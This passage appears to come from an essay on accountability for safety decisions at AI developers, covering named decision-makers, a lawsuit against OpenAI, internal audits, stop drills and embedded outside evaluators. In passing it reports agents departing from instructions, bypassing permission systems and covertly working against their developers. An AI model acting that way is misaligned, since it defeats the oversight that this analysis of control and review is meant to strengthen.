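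The other regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, evaluated the regime in 2020. About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator about its own rules, and there was no comparison group. The evaluation cannot show that banks lost less money or treated customers better.

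Penalties have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a colleague he had helped to hire. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job.

The second case is closer to a model release. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved 5.2 million customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed immediately and locked many of them out. The bank paid £48.65 million in fines. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The same issue could come up at any AI developer if an executive released a model without enough assurance that the safety team was ready.

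The small number of cases might mean that managers have become more careful, or that it is hard to prove what steps were reasonable. A developer can copy the statements of responsibilities and use reasonable steps as the standard for its own reviews, but it cannot reproduce a regulator's power to fine Haldane.

### A name on each decision

The British rules mostly name a person for each area of business, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would have a developer also name one for each consequential decision. They say a developer's public account of who can say no should include the date the arrangement took effect, a number that outsiders could check, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested or an admission that there has not been one. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops.

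An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would learn that the record existed, who made the decision, whether anyone had challenged it and what happened. Junior critics' names would stay private, but the record would name anyone who overrode a warning. Every AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and a date on which it stops unless somebody renews it. This would be useful at a developer whose agents keep running after the researcher who started them moves to another project.

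The proposal is sensible but untested. It lists fifty older examples of similar rules, from Roman vetoes to car recalls, and acknowledges that these illustrate the idea without showing that it would work for AI. It also states, without giving evidence, that signing their names does not slow down surgeons, pilots or judges. Three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, which they disclose.

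One worry is that the company will name a scapegoat. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board faulted both the operator and Uber's weak safety procedures and supervision. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was the easiest person to identify, though she had little say over how Uber ran its tests.

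Recording the decision-maker's name beforehand makes it harder to choose a scapegoat after an accident, but a company could still choose one in advance. OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive delegate decisions but doesn't specify how senior the designee must be. The decision-maker should control the schedule and enough money to pay for a delay, and whoever appointed them should be accountable for the appointment.

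People can also use records to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that someone with too much to lose personally will choose whatever is easiest to defend. Haldane might delay Larch for a month just to avoid a difficult meeting, or attach ninety pages of test results so that nobody could say he had hidden anything. The developer can discourage this by requiring a record only for overrides and severe risks, and limiting it to one page. The committee should also question executives about some of the releases they delayed, so that they can't avoid explaining themselves by saying no.

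Lawyers may object that a plaintiff could obtain the record. In 1999, for example, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors to six people burned when their Chevrolet caught fire. The jurors had seen an engineer's memo that put the cost of deaths from fuel fires at $2.40 a car. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion. Haldane's entry about an expected loss of $3 million could seem just as callous to a jury.

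Having no record can also be expensive. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, partly because the board's records showed no regular discussion of aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware companies too, and Delaware courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. A frank record would help directors prove they did both. It is probably safest to write the record with a lawyer's advice but not let the lawyer remove the objection.

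The last difficulty is that recording a single name may make a shared decision look like one person's. If three senior leaders at OpenAI can each veto a training run and none of them does, all three have approved it. The record should name all three and the part of the risk each considered, rather than treat the chief scientist as the sole decider just because he signed last. For Larch, it would name the head of security for the 3% estimate, Haldane for relying on it, and Doyle for the connections that remained open.

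### Pay and promotion

Haldane's bonus may influence him more than a meeting in three weeks. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research in which lenders had fewer defaults on the mortgages they made when their risk managers received a larger share of the total pay for top executives. Those lenders may also have been more careful in other ways.

After hackers linked to China broke into American officials' email in 2023, Microsoft announced that a third of the individual part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on cybersecurity. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus, and it roughly halved it to $5.2 million. His total pay for the year still rose by more than 60%, to about $79 million, mostly in shares.

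Safety bonuses can also reward the wrong thing. Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon rig, called 2010 its best year for safety and raised its executives' bonuses for that year, although eleven people had died on the rig. The company's way of measuring safety gave a lot of weight to how often accidents happened. The executives later donated the safety part of their bonuses to a fund for the families.

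Frontier developers have published little about how safety findings affect anyone's pay. A bonus for having no incidents would encourage staff not to report them. It would be better to hold back part of Haldane's launch bonus for a year, and reduce it if the committee finds that he ignored a warning without answering it in writing. Pruitt also needs protection, so neither Haldane nor the product lead whose launch she almost delayed should have a part in deciding her next promotion.

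### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack shows how far the law is from holding a named person accountable. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI organisations as defendants but no executive or employee. It also lists "Does 1-100", a placeholder that lets the state add defendants later.

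The complaint attributes the attack to OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and to an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, someone chose to run each test and someone was supposed to apply each policy, but the state attributes all of this conduct to the company.

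OpenAI has complained that the state singled it out, but it has also defended its response to the attack. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had since made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with such behaviour by its models. He cited the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions, Broadband Breakfast reports.

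The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. The state served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. The California Attorney General says the company answered with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. If OpenAI kept decision records, they would be among the most useful documents in this dispute.

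There are good reasons to sue the company, since one employee could not pay for the harm or change how OpenAI runs its tests, and no one person creates a culture. But if the state wins, the company and its owners, including the foundation, will bear the cost. Whoever approved the restart on 7 July may never have to explain it, and may by now have left or been promoted.

The state might learn that person's name as the case proceeds, but this could take years. OpenAI's own safety committee could ask who it was. The committee would not need to publish the answer or punish anyone, since the person may have had good reasons and bad information. It would only need to hear those reasons directly from that person.

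## Testing whether the arrangement works

The developer handled the finding about Larch well, but Joan Pruitt was a capable owner with time to spare that week, and Peter Haldane knew that directors would question him. The same rules could be failing for findings that nobody argued about. Frances Doyle's committee therefore asks Martin Leigh, the company's internal auditor, to check a whole quarter's findings.

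### The three-lines model

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to its directors, not to the managers whose work they check. They form the last line in the three-lines model, which many banks use to organise risk management. The Institute of Internal Auditors promoted the model in 2013 as three "lines of defense" and revised it in 2020.

| Line | Job | At Larch's developer |
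|---|---|---|
| First | Run an activity and manage its risks | The product lead and the engineers |
| Second | Set rules for the first line, advise it and monitor it | The head of safety, the head of security and their staff |
| Third | Check whether the first two lines do their jobs | Martin Leigh |

Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed this model for AI companies in a 2023 article. He argued that it could find risks that nobody was covering and help a board oversee management. In a separate paper on internal audit, he conceded that an audit team costs money, adds friction and has little empirical support. The EU's code of practice calls for a similar division of roles, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve developers it assessed 0% for internal audit.

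Safety teams fit the model awkwardly. A team that builds a filter against malicious software is managing that risk itself, so somebody else should judge whether the filter is good enough, but a small developer may have nobody else who understands it.

A more serious objection is that the model adds reviewers without giving any of them power. The parliamentary commission whose complaints led to Britain's Senior Managers regime found that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security, blurred responsibilities and left risk and audit staff without the standing to challenge the people who made the money. The American bank Wells Fargo had all three lines in 2016, when regulators fined it $185 million because its staff had opened accounts that customers never asked for.

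Events at OpenAI support the objection. Two employees had already told executives that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, so another reviewer reporting to the same executives would probably have achieved nothing. An auditor could have taken the gap to the directors, who could have demanded an answer. The audit model is therefore worth adopting once a company has settled who decides, but it cannot replace that step. Leigh has no right to order repairs to Larch, but he can give Doyle a list of repairs that nobody made, and she can order them.

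### Tracing a finding from start to finish

Leigh begins with the company's register, which lists 80 findings for the quarter. He draws 20 at random and adds every severe finding the draw missed. If ten of the 80 entries are wrong, a random 20 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only one is wrong, the chance is 25%, which is why he checks all the severe findings.

For each finding in the sample, he looks for the owner's acceptance, the decision with its reasons, and a test of any repair. He also checks that the person who decided had the right to decide, and that the reasons date from before the launch. He wants to see the repair working, because someone can mark a ticket "done" without fixing the problem. For Larch, he asks the evaluator for the output of her Tuesday tests, then tries to connect a payroll system himself.

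Next, Leigh talks privately to the person who raised each finding. He asks whether the register describes what she reported, whether anyone told her the outcome, and whether she would report something similar again. One researcher tells him that she had warned of agents bypassing the permission system. Her warning was recorded in the register as a "minor permissions issue", and the executive who dismissed it had read only the register. The paperwork was complete, so Leigh could not have discovered the discrepancy by reading it.

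Leigh also has to look for findings that nobody entered in the register, since checking its existing entries won't reveal them. He picks two launches, reads the test results, alerts and staff messages from the month before each one, and checks whether the findings in them reached the register. An accountant does the same when she starts from the delivery notes and looks for each one in the ledger to find unrecorded sales.

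An outsider without access to the register can still ask the company for one recent example of a decision that changed because of a safety finding, and ask to speak to the person who raised the finding. Even a company that must withhold the technical details should be able to say who did what.

### What the quarter's numbers show and hide

| Stage | Findings | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
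| Somebody recorded the finding | 80 | – |
| An owner accepted it | 72 | 8 (10%) |
| Someone decided by the deadline | 54 | 18 (25%) |
| The decider ordered a fix | 40 | 14 (26%) |
| Someone verified the fix | 30 | 10 (25%) |

Doing nothing can be the right decision, so the 38% success rate from dividing 30 by 80 is too harsh. If the deciders had good reasons in all 14 cases where they ordered no fix, 44 findings reached a proper end. Of the 36 that did not, eight had no owner, 18 had an owner but no decision on time, and ten had a fix that nobody had tested.

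More findings stall while waiting for a decision than at any other stage. Haldane was the decision-maker for 15 of the 18 late findings, so the company should pass some of his smaller decisions to product leads. Naming more owners would not help. When the deadline passed, a default restricted the activity in 11 of the 18 cases, but nobody had set a default in the other seven, and the work continued.

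The ten untested fixes, though fewer, may be more dangerous than the late decisions, because people follow up on a late decision but not on a fix they believe is in place.

Totals may also not show which findings the company fixed. Suppose 60 of the 80 findings were minor, such as Larch putting the wrong date on an invitation, and 20 were serious. If 27 of the 30 verified fixes were for minor findings, the company fixed 45% of the minor findings but only 15% of the serious ones. If the directors judge a manager by the total, the manager has a strong incentive to fix the easy findings first.

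Whether a decision counts as on time depends on who set the deadline. Leigh finds that nine of the 54 on-time decisions came after customers had the model, because the owners had chosen deadlines in the week after launch. He counts these nine as late, which leaves 45 on time, and starts recording how many days each decision took.

He can roughly estimate how many findings are missing from the register. In the messages and alerts from the two launches he finds 25 safety findings, of which 20 are in the register. If the register caught the same share everywhere, the quarter's true total was about 80 ÷ 0.8, or 100, and owners accepted 72% of the findings instead of 90%. The true total is probably higher, because some people never mention what they saw in a message.

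A developer can report good figures for one quarter while its backlog grows. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for uncertainties about one generation of models that remain without proper assessment when the developer trains or releases the next. They want developers to publish how long each generation took to build, and how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review that the team had defined in advance. Neither number measures safety, since a review's length does not determine its quality, but outsiders could compare the two to see if checking was falling behind. They also suggest recording how long a developer takes to understand a warning sign. At OpenAI this took about two months, from the odd traffic in May to the July audit.

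### Rehearsing a stop

In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted a live database by mistake. His colleagues then discovered that none of their five methods of backing up or copying the data was working reliably. They could have learned this earlier by trying to restore data from the backups. Similarly, an AI developer that has never rehearsed stopping work over a safety finding may discover that its procedure fails only when it needs to use it.

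At two o'clock on a Sunday morning, with Doyle's permission, Leigh sends the responder on duty a realistic alert about an agent in a small test run. The responder does not know it is a drill. She recognises the danger in six minutes, then spends 40 minutes looking for someone to approve a pause, although the rules let her order one herself. The run stops 20 seconds after she gives the order. Telling every responder that they may order a pause themselves could save those 40 minutes. Leigh then watches whether the project's leader restarts the run without the required approval.

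Suppose the developer holds 20 drills and all of them succeed. If a stop fails with probability *p*, and one drill does not affect another, the chance of 20 successes in a row is

(1 − *p*)²⁰

A stop that fails with probability *p* passes all 20 drills with probability (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. After 20 drills without a failure, the developer can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 14%, or roughly one emergency in seven. It would need 59 drills without a failure to rule out rates above 5%, and 299 to rule out rates above 1%.

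No company will wake its staff for 299 drills, but software can test the switch every night for very little money. The expensive staff drills can then test whether people know when to use it. The two failure rates need separate records, because a switch that always works doesn't help if the responder spends hours seeking permission to use it.

The calculation is also valid only if drills resemble emergencies. In 2015 undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. The screeners would presumably have done better if they had been warned. Drills should therefore be unannounced and include awkward conditions, such as a research lead who telephones to object. A responder who stops a small, unimportant run might not halt one that had already cost $50 million. Rosenbacke and colleagues want someone independent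 to observe the tests, which would make it harder for the company to rehearse only the easy ones.

### Why the number of stops is a poor score

Directors cannot judge whether the arrangement works from the number of real stops alone. A developer that stopped twelve runs might be vigilant or might keep starting dangerous work, while one that stopped none might catch problems when designing its tests or might ignore its safety staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend looking at why each stop happened. Setting a target for stops would be worse than counting them, because staff could meet it by halting jobs that did not matter.

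Larch doesn't add to the count, since the developer released it on schedule. But the developer changed the release twice because someone without the right to decide objected, once after Pruitt's recommendation to Haldane and again after her appeal to Doyle. A developer whose safety staff had authority only on paper would make few changes of this kind.

Suppose staff challenged 12 of the quarter's 54 timely decisions and five of the 12 changed. Leigh still has to read all five, because some of the changes may not be real concessions. Postponing a launch by a day may have been a token gesture, and an executive can propose something extreme to leave himself room to give way. The number of changed decisions can also fall for a good reason, because product leads who expect a challenge may improve their plans beforehand. If none of the 12 had changed, the deciders could have been right every time,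 but Leigh would want to ask the challengers why they thought they had lost.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Leigh is paid by the company he audits, so the directors may also want an outsider's opinion. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. The agreements differ in what the evaluators may see and what they may publish, and generous access does not make up for strict limits on publication, or vice versa.

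Anthropic went first, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Otherwise, Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

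OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The work is narrower than at Anthropic. For example, six people will spend four months on Apollo's study of whether models covertly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides the study into four questions, including whether training rewards such behaviour and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

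| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what an internal risk assessor sees | Its findings on risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions |
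| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from the largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety cases | Results on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

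Interviews are an important part of any trace, and OpenAI restricts them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has selected, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standard for such work exists yet. These rules might be tolerable for a study of models, but they would seriously weaken an audit of decisions, because the people who know most about a refused finding may not be on the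 company's list.

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A longer assessment that Transluce and OpenAI intend for 2027 may come closer, since it would cover how test results inform release decisions. METR's right to publish on Anthropic's practices already seems broad enough to include how Anthropic handles findings.

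Sam Altman promised in September that outsiders would get "employee-like" access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot does not meet that description. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If the quotation is accurate, a reassuring report from Apollo would be weak evidence about the company's other models.

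Time matters as well as access. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI, and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents that they considered less reliable than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

OpenAI has legitimate secrets to protect, and its agreements with assessors include some safeguards against misuse of that secrecy. Apollo can say when OpenAI's redactions weakened a conclusion, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access the company refused. But Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use, and the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model.

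### Power to stop

Under the reported terms, none of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank does not pay its supervisor directly, and that the supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Even a supervisor with these powers may not prevent a bank from failing. Switzerland's regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

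There is a reasonable case against also giving an evaluator the power to stop a project. A developer might show less to someone who could halt its largest project, and six visitors may misjudge a risk that hundreds of employees understand better. An evaluator who finds something alarming can instead take it to someone who already has that power.

Transluce has such a route. It will give an unredacted report to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which, under the company's agreement with California, can halt a release. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee, though its published terms do not require the committee to respond to the findings. A later reviewer could therefore trace Transluce's most serious finding like an internal one, by checking who owned it, what the committee decided before the next release, and whether anyone tested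 the fix.
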